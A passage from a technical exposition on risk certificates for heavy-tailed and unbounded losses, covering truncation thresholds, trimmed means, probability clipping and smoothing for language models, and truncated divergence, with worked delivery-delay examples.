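The empirical risk here is the ordinary average of the uncapped losses. Truncation achieves the rate n^(−(p−1)/p) even if the loss has infinite variance.

The proof is short. For any u ≥ 0 and p between 1 and 2,

e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p.

Both sides equal 1 at u = 0, and the right side remains at least as large as the left as u increases. Setting u = tℓ with t > 0 and taking expectations shows that the expectation of e^(−tℓ) is at most 1 − t·risk + t^p·m_p/p, which is at most exp(−t·risk + t^p·m_p/p) because 1 + x never exceeds e^x. Multiplying over n independent examples bounds the expectation of exp(tD), where D is again the sum over the examples of the risk minus the observed loss. The rest of the argument is the same as for Hoeffding's inequality.

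Hoeffding's inequality needed a maximum loss to control exp(tD). No maximum is needed here because the exponent contains −tℓ, so a large loss makes the exponential small. Only a very negative loss could make it large, and the loss is never negative.

### Why one side is enough

A certificate is false only if the empirical risk is too far below the true risk, since an empirical risk that is too high just makes the certificate loose.

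These two errors have very different probabilities when the tail is heavy. Suppose again that n = 10,000 and m_2 = 100, and that the loss is a million hours for one delivery in ten billion and zero for the rest, which makes the second moment exactly 100. The sample has a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a delivery, and a single one raises the empirical risk by 100 hours. If the sample contains none, the empirical risk is too low by only 0.0001 hours, because a loss that rare contributes little to the risk unless its second moment is enormous.

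The general bounds have the same asymmetry. Chebyshev's inequality, the standard guarantee when only a second moment is known, limits the upward error to √(m_2/(nδ)). The one-sided inequality limits the downward error to √(2·m_2·log(1/δ)/n).

| Permitted failure probability | Limit on upward error (hours) | Limit on downward error (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.37 |
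| 1 in a million | 100 | 0.53 |

Statisticians have good reason to cap their data or use another robust method when they want an estimate that is neither too high nor too low, but a company that only wants an upper bound on its risk doesn't need to. Capping can still help the company by keeping one extreme observation from loosening the bound.

### Many candidates without a cap

For a finite list of candidate models, the company can split the failure probability among them as before. With a million equally weighted models, log(1/δ) becomes log(1,000,000/δ), and the margin at 95% confidence rises from 0.24 to 0.58 hours.

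Eshima and colleagues also cover infinite classes of models. They consider the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over the class, which is a function of the sample. McDiarmid's inequality, the usual tool for such functions, requires that replacing one example changes the function by no more than a fixed amount. An unbounded loss breaks this condition, because one delivery with a very large loss can lower the gap for some models without limit.

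To apply their inequality, one only has to control how much replacing one example could raise the gap. A model's gap rises most when the new loss is zero, and the rise is then the old loss divided by n. A bound on the p-th moment of each model's loss is enough to control this. The resulting guarantee holds for every model at once, with the same margin as for a single model plus twice the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely the losses of some model in the class can match a random pattern of plus and minus signs. Here the complexity is an average over samples from the unknown distribution, so the company needs a separate argument to bound it. Eshima and colleagues note that the moment bound alone doesn't ensure that the complexity is finite or that it shrinks with more data.

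A PAC-Bayes version follows from an older theorem. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* gives a bound for losses that satisfy a condition on the expectation of e^(−tℓ) for positive t. Although its theorem is usually associated with light tails, the inequality in the proof above shows that every non-negative loss with a finite second moment satisfies the condition. In the worked example, the result is

risk ≤ empirical risk + √( 2·m_2·(1.1·17 + log(10eπ²/δ))/n ),

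and the margin comes to 0.74 hours. If the ordinary average loss is 1 hour, the certificate is 1.74 hours, compared with about 2.2 for the capped method under the same freedom to choose the predictor after seeing the data. Most of the improvement comes from dropping the factor of 1.39 on the empirical risk. The uncapped certificate would lose this advantage if a few very large losses had raised the ordinary average by about half an hour.

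The capped method is still better when the company can justify a moment bound with p above 2 and the model has almost no loss on the sample. Its margin then shrinks faster than 1/√n. The uncapped inequality's margin doesn't, because that inequality only covers p up to 2.

Some problems allow a guarantee with neither a cap nor a moment bound. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* covers cases where each model has a largest loss but the class has none. For example, a linear model with inputs of bounded size has bounded outputs, but the limit grows with the model's weights. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately, then averages an exponential of the squared range over a distribution over models that is fixed in advance. That average is finite only if the distribution gives very little probability to models with very large ranges. The researcher has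 to know a range for each model, which on some problems is easier to justify than a moment bound.

### The assumption both methods share

Truncation and the one-sided inequality both need m_p as an input, and the sample can't confirm it. Some results ask for a bound on the variance σ² instead. Since the second moment equals the variance plus the squared risk, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues substitute that sum into their bound and solve for the risk. The same step in the one-sided inequality gives

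risk ≤ (empirical risk + rσ)/(1 − r), where r = √(2·log(1/δ)/n),

provided r is below 1. For 10,000 deliveries and 95% confidence, r is 0.024, so the division adds only about 2.5%. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds based on the variance had margins that grew with 1/δ instead of its logarithm. At δ = 0.05, those quantities are 20 and 3. But the sample can't confirm a variance bound either.

Suppose the company assumes m_2 = 100, but one delivery in 100,000 has a loss of a million hours. These deliveries alone contribute 10 hours to the risk and ten million to the second moment. A sample of 10,000 will probably contain none of them. If the average loss in such a sample is 1 hour, the one-sided certificate for a fixed model is about 1.24 hours, and the capped certificate in the worked example is 2.1 hours. Both are far below the true risk. With a correct value of m_2, the one-sided margin would have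 been 77 hours.

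## How can the threshold be chosen when the tail is unknown?

A company that knows a moment bound can calculate a good threshold in advance, but few companies know one. The natural alternative is to choose the threshold using data. Whether that is safe depends on how the company uses the data and what it wants the threshold for.

### Stability against bias

Suppose the company only wants a good estimate of its average loss, not a guarantee. It caps n observations at t and averages them. Lowering the cap makes the average vary less from sample to sample, because a single huge observation can no longer dominate it, but also makes the average underestimate the true mean by more. The *mean squared error*, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the truth, is the estimate's variance plus its squared bias. The size of the bias is the average amount by which capping reduces a loss.

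Fithian and Wager calculate the variance and squared bias for a tail of the form P(X > x) ≈ x^(−1/γ), with γ between 1/2 and 1, so that the mean is finite and the variance infinite. The second moment of an observation capped at t is the integral of 2u·P(X > u) from 0 to t, which grows like t^(2−1/γ). The variance of the average therefore grows like t^(2−1/γ)/n, while the squared bias shrinks like t^(2−2/γ). The two are of the same size when t^(1/γ) is proportional to n, so the best threshold grows like n^γ and the mean squared error falls like n^(2γ−2).

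If a loss X satisfies P(X > x) = x^(−3/2) for x ≥ 1, then γ = 2/3 and its mean is 3. Capping X at t ≥ 1 lowers the mean by 2/√t.

| Sample size | Threshold | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| 1,000 | 161 (best) | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.388 | 0.0004 | 0.389 |
| 1,000,000 | 161 | 0.00004 | 0.0248 | 0.0249 |
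| 1,000,000 | 15,876 (best) | 0.00049 | 0.00025 | 0.00074 |

A thousand times as much data raises the best threshold about a hundredfold and cuts the error by a factor of 87, close to the factor of 100 that the formula predicts. If the variance were finite, the error of a plain average would fall by a factor of 1,000. A company that kept its old threshold of 161 would have 33 times the error it would have with the new best threshold.

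At the best threshold, the expected number of observations above it is about one half for both sample sizes. For a general γ, this number is about 1/γ − 1, which is always less than one. In this example, about 60% of samples contain nothing above the best threshold, and capping helps only in the others.

This helps explain a crude rule that Fithian and Wager take from the statistician Louis-Paul Rivest, which caps everything at the second-largest observation. In the simulation described earlier, the rule had a mean squared error of 0.90, against 0.64 for the best fixed threshold. Fithian and Wager also drew samples of 200,000 users from a Facebook advertising experiment. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the rule's error would typically be about $89 million. Their own method cut this to $54 million by using the shape of the tail among three million users who saw a different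 page layout.

Without extra data of that kind, choosing the threshold differently cannot improve the rate in general. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) gives the smallest worst-case error for distributions with a bounded k-th moment, where k is between 1 and 2. This error falls like n^(−2(1−1/k)), and the truncated mean achieves it. With k close to 1/γ, this matches the earlier rate n^(2γ−2).

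### Picking the best-looking certificate

A poor threshold makes an estimate less accurate, but choosing the threshold that gives the lowest certificate can be worse, because it changes how often the certificate is false.

Suppose the loss is 1 hour for one delivery in ten, 100 hours for one in a thousand, and zero otherwise. From 10,000 deliveries, the company computes two certificates for the full risk, with caps at 1 hour and 100 hours, and adds the exact removed tail to each. Each certificate fails for 5% of samples. The one with the 1-hour cap fails when the sample contains unusually few delays, which depends almost entirely on the roughly 1,000 short ones. The one with the 100-hour cap fails when the sample contains too few long delays, of which the company expects ten, and this is nearly independent of whether the first certificate fails.

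Both certificates are meant to exceed the true risk, so the smaller one is false whenever either is. That happens for about 9.5% of samples, so a company that reports the smaller one with "95% confidence" is wrong almost twice as often as it says. With twenty thresholds whose failures were independent, the smallest certificate would be false for 64% of samples. Neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same capped losses, so their failures mostly coincide and the actual error rate is usually lower, but the company can't calculate how much lower without knowing the distribution.

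The two certificates can be compared only because both include the removed tail. Lowering the cap can make a certificate on the capped loss alone as small as one likes, since a loss capped at 0.01 hours never averages more than 0.01 hours.

### Three procedures that keep the certificate valid

The following procedures protect the part of the certificate that the company computes from capped data. A limit on the removed tail still has to come from an assumption, because none of them supplies one.

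The simplest method is to fix the threshold before seeing the data, but the guess may be bad. In the earlier worked example, with a second-moment bound of 100, the margin was 0.005·τ + 25/τ, and the best threshold was 71 hours. A threshold that is wrong by a factor c in either direction multiplies the margin by (c + 1/c)/2. Doubling or halving the best threshold therefore increases the margin by only 25%, while missing it by a factor of ten makes the margin about five times as large.

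A company with no basis for a guess can set the threshold on a separate part of the data. Conditional on that part, the threshold is a constant, so the usual theorem applies to the remaining observations. The smaller sample widens the margin. If the margin shrinks like 1/√n, setting aside a twentieth of the data, as Thomas and his co-authors did for off-policy evaluation, widens it by 2.6%. Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson proposed an estimator that uses half the data for this step. It takes two quantiles of one half and caps the other half at them from above and below (Zuo, 2022, *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean*). At the same rate, a split of that size widens the margin by 41%. A small pilot sample may contain no extreme losses and so lead to a poor threshold, but this only loosens the certificate.

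The third procedure is to list K thresholds in advance and split the failure probability equally among their certificates, as the company did among candidate models. The company can then report the smallest certificate, but the split adds log K to the log(1/δ) term. The list can be short, because a cap within a factor of √2 of the best increases the margin by at most 6%. The 21 powers of two from 1 to 1,048,576 hours cover almost any plausible cap, and log 21 is 3.0. In the worked example, this raises the complexity term from 25 to 28, and the width term rises in proportion, from 0.005·τ to 0.0056·τ. The best cap on the list is 64 hours, with a margin of 0.36 + 0.39 = 0.75 instead of 0.71. This is slightly better than the 0.80 obtained earlier by fixing a threshold for each interval of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

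The grid increases the penalty proportionally more for a single fixed model, because log(1/δ) is the only term it adds to. At 95% confidence that term rises from 3.0 to 6.0, and a Hoeffding penalty, which depends on its square root, grows by 42%. But the company can then publish all 21 certificates. If they keep climbing as the cap rises, large losses matter, but if they level off, the sample may have missed the large losses.

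### A quantile of the same sample

Winsorized and trimmed means use cutoffs computed from the same data they average. This is valid if the proof accounts for the cutoffs being random, which it can do in at least two ways.

*Separate versus Pooled Winsorization in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) bounds the estimate between two averages with fixed cutoffs. Suppose the company caps 10,000 losses at the sample's 99th percentile. The chance that this cutoff falls outside the range from the true 98.5th percentile to the true 99.5th is below one in 10,000. Raising a cap never lowers a capped average, so when the cutoff is inside that range, the company's average lies between the averages capped at those two true percentiles. Bernstein's inequality applies to both of these averages. For the Pareto-type loss in the table above, the two percentiles are about 16 and 34, and the corresponding capped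 means differ by 0.15, which is the uncertainty added by not knowing exactly where the cutoff fell.

*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) uses a different argument for an average that discards the k largest and k smallest values. Given the two cut points, the values between them behave like independent draws from the original distribution restricted to that interval. Those draws have a known range, so Bernstein's inequality applies wherever the cut points fall. The rest of the proof shows that the restricted distribution has nearly the same mean as the original. The number to discard depends on the confidence level, not the sample size. It is 5 from each end for 95% confidence and 16 from each end for a failure probability of one in a million.

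Their most general theorem has large constants. At 95% confidence, it limits the trimmed mean's error to about 41σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation, while Chebyshev's inequality gives 4.5σ/√n for the plain average. At a failure probability of one in a million, the trimmed mean has the smaller bound, 65σ/√n against 1,000σ/√n. Under further conditions, Oliveira and colleagues bring the constants close to those for a normal distribution.

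The trimmed mean also works when the variance is infinite. It then achieves the best rate for whichever moments exist, without anyone having to specify which ones do. But the error bound still depends on the unknown moment, so a company that needs a numerical guarantee has to assume a value for it.

A proof may also concern a different quantity from the one the company needs. Zuo's own estimator caps observations at a fixed number of typical deviations from the median, which lets it withstand corruption of almost half the data. For the ten parcels, the median is 1 hour and the typical deviation (the median distance from the median) is 0.5. With cutoffs three deviations away, the 40-hour loss counts as 2.5, and the average falls from 5 hours to 1.25. Zuo proves that this estimate is close to the capped mean of the distribution, which equals the true mean if the distribution is symmetric, but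 loss distributions rarely are.

High quantiles of heavy-tailed data are also unstable, which matters when comparing two groups. Internet companies check their experiments by giving both groups the same product, so any significant difference is a false alarm. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) describes an excess of these false alarms when analysts cap each group at its own high percentile. A suspected cause is that the two thresholds can differ noticeably by chance, which makes the capped means differ too. As a check, the paper suggests taking one percentile from the combined data. A company that compares two models on capped loss has the same reason to use one threshold for both.

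*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) concluded that there was no good practical way to tune the truncation level in off-policy evaluation. It notes that setting the level from quantiles of the importance weights does not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

### A ratio instead of a moment

In *Visible Tails*, Do and Nguyen (2026) ask what assumption could replace a known moment bound in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Earlier work had shown that, without some other assumption, a learner that is not given the moment parameters cannot match one that is.

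Their condition, *visibility*, limits how much unseen outcomes can add to the mean, relative to the spread of the remaining outcomes. If a set of outcomes has a small total probability p, a sample of about 1/p observations will often contain none of them. Visibility requires that, for any such set, leaving out its outcomes lowers the mean by at most a constant, a, times the standard error of a sample of that size from the remaining outcomes. If this holds, a margin based on the observed spread can also cover the unobserved part of the mean.

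For the Pareto-type loss with γ = 2/3, the largest thousandth of values raises the mean by 0.30. The standard error of 1,000 observations without those values is 0.14, so a value of a just above 2 is enough at that level. If the loss is instead a million hours for one delivery in a thousand and zero for the rest, a sample without such a delivery has a standard error of zero, so no value of a is large enough.

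Do and Nguyen build a strategy that discards the most extreme rewards and adds a margin, proportional to a, to account for the part of the mean lost with them. It achieves the right rate for every moment order without being given the order. Conversely, they prove that any strategy that limits its exploration in the usual way does very badly on every distribution that violates a corresponding version of the condition. The learner still has to be given both a and the range of probabilities that the condition covers, and it cannot confirm either from the data. Unlike a moment bound, a has no units. It stays the same if the company switches from hours to minutes or if all its losses double, so experience with one dataset may carry over more easily to another.

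### Thresholds that grow over time

When data arrive one at a time, a threshold suited to the first hundred observations is too low for the first million. The theorem of Thomas and his co-authors, as Chandak and colleagues restate it, allows a different threshold for each observation as long as all of them are fixed numbers. The thresholds can therefore follow a schedule that depends only on an observation's place in the sequence.

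*Prediction with expert advice* is a standard sequential problem. In each round a learner divides its trust among K experts and then sees every expert's loss. Its *regret* is the expected amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single expert. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, assume that the p-th moment of each loss is at most θ, for some p between 1 and 2. If the learner knows p and θ, it can compare its own loss with each expert's in round t and ignore any difference larger than

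(θt/(1 + log K))^(1/p).

This threshold has the same form as the best cap for a fixed sample, with the round number in place of the sample size. For p = 2, θ = 100 and ten experts, it is 55 in round 100 and 550 in round 10,000.

Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) showed in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* that the learner doesn't need to know θ when p = 2. Earlier algorithms that adapt to the size of the losses have guarantees with a term for the largest loss, and researchers had treated this term as minor. Suppose there are 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, and each loss is 1,000 with probability one in a million and otherwise zero. The second moment is then 1, and the main term of the guarantee, √(θT·log K) for K experts and T rounds, is about 215, while the expected largest loss is about 630.

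Moulin and colleagues avoid this term by setting the threshold proportional to the square root of the sum of squared differences so far. If a difference r exceeds a threshold B, ignoring it introduces an error of at most r²/B, by the same inequality that bounds the loss removed by zeroing. Summed over all rounds, these errors are at most a constant multiple of the final threshold, so they don't change the rate.

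Although this threshold is chosen from the data, the selection problem does not arise. The central inequality holds for every possible sequence of losses, so it has no failure probability that the choice could increase. The moment assumption is needed only in the final step, which averages over sequences.

For p below 2, a running total of squares is the wrong scale because a rare, very large difference inflates it, even though that difference has no direct effect on the update. The learner then adjusts too cautiously for a long time. Shibukawa and Ito replace the square r² with the smaller of r²/s and |r|, where s is the current scale. This quantity is at most |r|^p/s^(p−1) for every p between 1 and 2, so one algorithm achieves the best possible rate without knowing p or θ. Bandit learners can't do this in general because they see only one loss per round. Even with expert advice, the rate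 applies only to the gap between the learner and the best expert. It doesn't bound the learner's own loss, which can be large if the best expert is bad.

Kernel regression estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements. Engineers use it in controllers that must keep a machine within safe limits, so they need an error band that holds for all inputs and at all times. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, give one for heavy-tailed measurements. They replace the t-th measurement by 0 if its size exceeds

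v^(1/p) · t^(1/(2p)),

where v bounds the p-th moment of the measurements. For p = 2 and v = 100, this cap is 32 at the hundredth measurement and 100 at the ten-thousandth. It grows more slowly than the cap for expert advice, and the part of the band that covers noise is proportional to it.

Teutsch and colleagues cover all times at once by splitting the failure probability among them, as one would across a grid, with time t getting 6δ/(π²t²). At t = 10,000 this adds about 19 to log(1/δ). Their alternative for noise with a known variance applies Chebyshev's inequality to uncapped data, where the same split multiplies the band's width at that time by about 12,800. But the capped version requires more information. Its moment bound applies to the measurements and not just the noise, so the engineer must also know a limit on the unknown function.

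The parcel company faces a similar issue if it recomputes its certificate every day and stops collecting data when the number looks good. It is then selecting the sample size instead of the threshold, and it must divide the failure probability among the days.

### A threshold for estimation is not a level of harm

All these methods choose a cap for its effect on an estimate or a margin. A company may also want a threshold that marks where a loss becomes serious. Suppose it carries medicines that spoil after 48 hours. That limit depends on the medicines and stays the same however many records the company has.

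The best cap for estimating the mean depends on the sample size and how heavy the tail is, rather than on which delays are tolerable. In the Pareto-type example, it rises from 161 to 15,876 as the sample grows. A company whose worst delays become more extreme should also raise this cap. A cap set at a fixed level of harm is a poor choice for this purpose. In the same example, a cap at 10 leaves the estimate 0.63 too low however much data the company collects.

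If the company wants to know how often medicines spoil, it can certify that frequency directly by scoring each delivery 1 if it was more than 48 hours late and 0 otherwise. This loss has width 1, so with 10,000 deliveries and one fixed model, the penalty at 95% confidence is 0.012, with no assumption about the tail. The certificate bounds the frequency of spoilage but not the damage from each case.

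If the company chose the 161-hour cap to minimize the error of an average, the figure reflects the sample size and the shape of the tail, and nobody has considered what happens to a parcel that is 161 hours late. A regulator who sees "losses capped at 161 hours" in a safety document could easily assume someone had judged that limit acceptable.

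## What changes when predicted probabilities are kept away from zero?

Suppose someone flips a fair coin ten times and estimates the probability of heads as the share of flips that came up heads. This is the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the one that makes the observed flips most probable. All ten flips come out the same with probability 1/512. The estimate then gives the other side probability zero, so the expected log loss on the next flip is infinite. Because this can happen with positive probability, the expected log loss over all possible samples is also infinite. The same is true after a million flips, since they could still all come out the same.

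In *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021) prove the same for classifiers whose probabilities depend on an input. In the simplest version of their example, the input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of the input. The classifier can be any step function with a single step, including one that gives label 1 probability 0 for inputs below 1/3 and probability 1 for inputs above 2/3. With probability 3⁻ⁿ, all n training examples fall outside the middle third and have the labels this function predicts. Its training loss is then zero, so maximum likelihood can select it. It will be certain about every new example and wrong about half of them.

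*Multiclass classification for multidimensional functional data through deep neural networks* (Wang and Cao, 2023) assumes that every class's true probability stays above a fixed positive floor for every input. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber object to such assumptions for image data, where a clear picture often leaves almost no doubt about the label. The assumption also isn't enough by itself, because a floor has to apply to the predictions to prevent infinite loss. In the coin example, both true probabilities are one half, but the estimate still gives one outcome a probability of zero.

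### Scores that add up to more than one

Probability clipping applies the floor p_min during scoring, so the clipped probabilities can add up to more than 1. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, they add up to 1.00009 for an image classifier that is certain of one label out of ten, which hardly matters. For a language model that is certain of one token out of 50,000, the total is 1.5, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 would add 0.41 nats to every loss.

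Because of this surplus, a false forecast can have a lower clipped loss than the truth. Suppose the next token is "Paris" with probability 0.8, and each of 20,000 other tokens has probability 10⁻⁵. A model that reports exactly these probabilities has an expected log loss of 2.48 nats, the lowest possible. A model that is certain of "Paris" has an infinite expected log loss but an expected clipped loss of 2.30 nats.

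A score is *strictly proper* if forecasters can get the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. The ordinary log score is strictly proper, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who train a language model to forecast real-world events in *AlphaBet*, point out that it no longer is once probabilities have a floor.

The simplest case is a single rare event. Suppose a parcel gets lost with probability q, which is above p_min. A forecaster who reports q has an expected loss of

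q·log(1/q) + (1 − q)·log(1/(1 − q)),

and for small q the second term is almost exactly q. A forecaster who reports zero loses nothing when the parcel arrives and log(1/p_min) when it doesn't, so the expected loss is q·log(1/p_min). Reporting zero is therefore better when log(1/p_min) is less than log(1/q) + 1, which means that q is less than about e·p_min, or 2.7 times the floor.

| True probability | Expected clipped loss, reporting the truth | Expected clipped loss, reporting zero |
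|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 0.00002 | 2.36 | 2.30 |
| 0.00005 | 5.45 | 5.76 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 11.5 |

*Losses in units of 0.0001 nats, with p_min = 0.00001.*

A forecaster does best to report zero for every event whose probability is below the crossover and the true probability for every event above it. Ye and colleagues use a floor of 0.001, which puts the crossover near 0.0027, so a forecaster does best to report zero for an event with a 1-in-400 chance. They use the floored log score only in a side experiment and train their main models on the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 for the actual outcome, 0 for the others).

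Capping the log score differently would not avoid the problem. According to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), when there are more than two outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome, apart from rescaling or adding a constant. Because the log score is unbounded, a bounded score must either take the other probabilities into account or stop being strictly proper, which means honest reports are no longer uniquely optimal. The Brier score takes the other probabilities into account. It is strictly proper and never exceeds 2, but it barely penalizes mistakes about rare events. If the true probability is 0.00002, reporting zero raises the expected Brier score by less than a billionth. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very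 low and extremely low probabilities matters, because it forces forecasters to think carefully before reporting an extremely low one.

Clipping also breaks the additivity of log loss. Without clipping, the loss on a joint forecast of two independent events equals the sum of the losses on separate forecasts. If each event is assigned probability 10⁻⁴ and both happen, the total loss is 18.4 nats either way. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, the losses on the separate forecasts still total 18.4 nats, but the joint forecast of 10⁻⁸ is raised to the floor, so its loss is only 11.5 nats. The clipped loss of a document therefore depends on whether the floor applies to each token or to the document as a whole.

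### The cost of a real predictor

Prediction smoothing avoids the surplus by mixing the model's distribution with a uniform distribution over the V outcomes. If the model gives an outcome probability p, the mixture gives it (1 − α)p + α/V, and these probabilities add up to 1. Each is at least α/V, so the mixture's log loss is at most log(V/α).

The extra loss on confident, correct predictions is limited too. Since p is at most 1, α/V is at least p·α/V, so the mixture's probability is at least p·(1 − α + α/V). Taking logarithms, the loss on any prediction rises by at most

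−log(1 − α + α/V),

which is close to α when α is small. The increase is this large only if the model was certain and right. An outcome to which the model gave less than 1/V has a lower loss after smoothing.

The loss that smoothing adds shrinks in proportion to α, while the ceiling on the total loss rises only with the logarithm of 1/α. With 50,000 tokens, cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the maximum added loss from 0.105 to 0.010 nats and raises the ceiling from 13.1 to 15.4 nats. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026), which studies how to find one set of forecasts that works for many loss functions at once, uses this tradeoff by setting α small enough that smoothing accounts for at most an eighth of the permitted error.

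In a certificate, the ceiling multiplies a penalty, so α can also be too small. Suppose the penalty is C times the ceiling, where C measures the model's complexity per training token. The best α minimizes

−log(1 − α + α/V) + C·log(V/α).

With b = 1 − 1/V, the derivative is b/(1 − bα) − C/α, which is zero when bα = C/(1 + C). For a large vocabulary b is almost 1, so the best α is about C/(1 + C), as Finzi and colleagues show. They give 1/9 as a typical value of C for a language model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and compressed to 3 bits per parameter, which makes the best α about 0.1.

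| α | Maximum cost of smoothing | Ceiling | C × ceiling | Cost plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 17.7 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 15.4 | 1.71 | 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 13.1 | 1.46 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 11.5 | 1.28 | 1.97 |

*In nats, with V = 50,000 and C = 1/9.*

This α depends only on quantities known before anyone looks at the losses, so Finzi and colleagues can use it without an extra penalty. Lotfi and colleagues choose α after training instead. They treat it as one more parameter in the model's description, which adds a few bits and lets them search for the best value without retraining. They also found that mixing in the uniform distribution token by token works better than mixing it in once for a whole document.

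At the best α, the cost and penalty together are at most

C·log V + (1 + C)·log(1 + C) + C·log(1/C).

Finzi and colleagues replace the last two terms with √(2C), which is simpler but larger. They call this smoothing term pessimistic, note that it would eventually dominate their bound for very large models, and suggest that a more sophisticated treatment of the unbounded loss might remove it. Keeping the two original terms from their proof would already give most of the improvement. At C = 0.001, those terms add up to 0.008, while √(2C) is 0.045, nearly six times as much, and this ratio grows as C shrinks. The bound as a whole still wouldn't shrink faster than √C, however, because a separate term for the variation in the losses also shrinks like √C.

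At α = 0.1, the mixture still predicts existing text reasonably well, since smoothing raises its loss by only about 0.1 nats per token. But it would generate text badly, because one token in ten would be drawn at random from the vocabulary and only 12% of 20-token sentences would contain no random tokens. Developers who generate text will therefore use the original model, which the certificate doesn't cover.

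A developer who trains a model on the smoothed loss and then deploys it without the mixture also faces a milder version of the honesty problem. The smoothed loss is lowest when the mixture matches the true probabilities, so the model has to compensate for the uniform part. With two outcomes and α = 0.00002, the uniform part contributes 0.00001 to each outcome's probability. If a parcel gets lost with probability 0.00002, the underlying model's best report is half that. For any event rarer than 0.00001, its best report is zero, although the mixture still assigns the event a probability of 0.00001.

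### When clipping a prediction is free

In regression with bounded targets, clipping predictions to the target range never increases the error. Suppose every delivery takes between 0 and 100 hours, and the model predicts 130. Replacing 130 with 100 brings the prediction 30 hours closer to the actual time, whatever that time is, so the squared error falls. Clipping every prediction to this range also gives the squared error a maximum. The company can deploy the clipped model, and a certificate for that model covers its entire loss.

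*Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes* (2016) gives the general condition under which a loss *can be clipped* at M: moving a prediction from outside the interval [−M, M] to the nearer end must never increase the loss. This holds when the targets lie in that interval and the loss is a convex function of the gap between prediction and target that is zero when the gap is zero. Squared and absolute error are both such functions.

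Clipping can remove the need to assume that linear predictions are bounded. Ridge regression fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and a guarantee from 1999 compares the total squared error of its clipped predictions with that of the best linear model. *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (2024) points out that a later proof of this result needed bounds on both the targets and the linear predictions, although its theorem mentioned only the bound on the targets. The 2024 paper proves the guarantee assuming only that the targets are bounded.

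Log loss can't be clipped in this sense. A two-class classifier usually produces a score that can be any real number, and the logistic function converts it into a probability. The loss keeps falling as the score for the correct label rises, so any cutoff increases the loss on some correct predictions. But *Regularized ERM on random subspaces* (2022) shows that limiting the score to between −log n and log n, where n is the sample size, raises the loss by at most 1/n. With 10,000 examples, the predicted probabilities then lie between about 0.0001 and 0.9999, the log loss is at most about 9.21 nats, and the limit adds no more than 0.0001 nats to the loss on any prediction.

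Clipping the score changes the predictor, and the two probabilities still add up to 1. The clipped predictor overstates the probability of very rare events, whereas a clipped loss encourages it to predict zero. If a parcel gets lost with probability 0.00002, a classifier that can't output less than 0.0001 overstates the risk fivefold.

### Capping the ratio to the truth

Bos and Schmidt-Hieber leave the predictions unchanged and cap the log ratio, which is the logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one. Averaged over outcomes drawn from the true distribution, this ratio gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the forecast. The divergence is the forecast's expected log loss minus that of a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, which is the minimum possible. The *truncated* divergence replaces any log ratio above a threshold B with B before averaging.

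If a forecaster is certain that a fair coin will land heads, the truncated divergence is B/2 − 0.35, which is 0.65 at B = 2 and 4.65 at B = 10. At B = 0.5 it is −0.10, so the overconfident forecast scores better than the true probabilities, whose divergence is 0. If the forecaster reports that a rare event with probability q is impossible, the truncated divergence is about q·(B − 1), which is negative whenever B is below 1.

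Clipping predicted probabilities at a floor p_min can give a wrong prediction a lower loss than the truth. The floor caps the log ratio at log(q/p_min), which is below 1 exactly when q is less than e·p_min, so a fixed floor always sets too low a cap for sufficiently rare events. The truncated divergence applies the same cap B to every outcome, however rare, so the truth always has the lowest value when B is at least 2. However, the truncated divergence requires the true probabilities, so it is useful in theorems but can't be computed on a test set.

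Those theorems still control something useful. The squared *Hellinger distance* H² between two distributions is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities, and it lies between 0 and 1. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber prove that for any B of at least 2,

H² ≤ ½ · (truncated divergence) ≤ 2e^(B/2) · H².

A model with a small truncated divergence thus has a small Hellinger distance from the truth. If H² is 0.0001, the model's probability for any event is within 0.014 of the true one, which is accurate for common events but not for rare ones. Assigning probability zero to an event whose true probability is 0.00002 gives an H² of just 0.00001, although the ordinary divergence is infinite.

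Their main theorem limits the truncated risk, which is the truncated divergence averaged over inputs and training samples, for neural networks trained close to the lowest achievable training loss. Up to logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, the limit is proportional to

B · n^(−(1+κ)β/((1+κ)β+d)).

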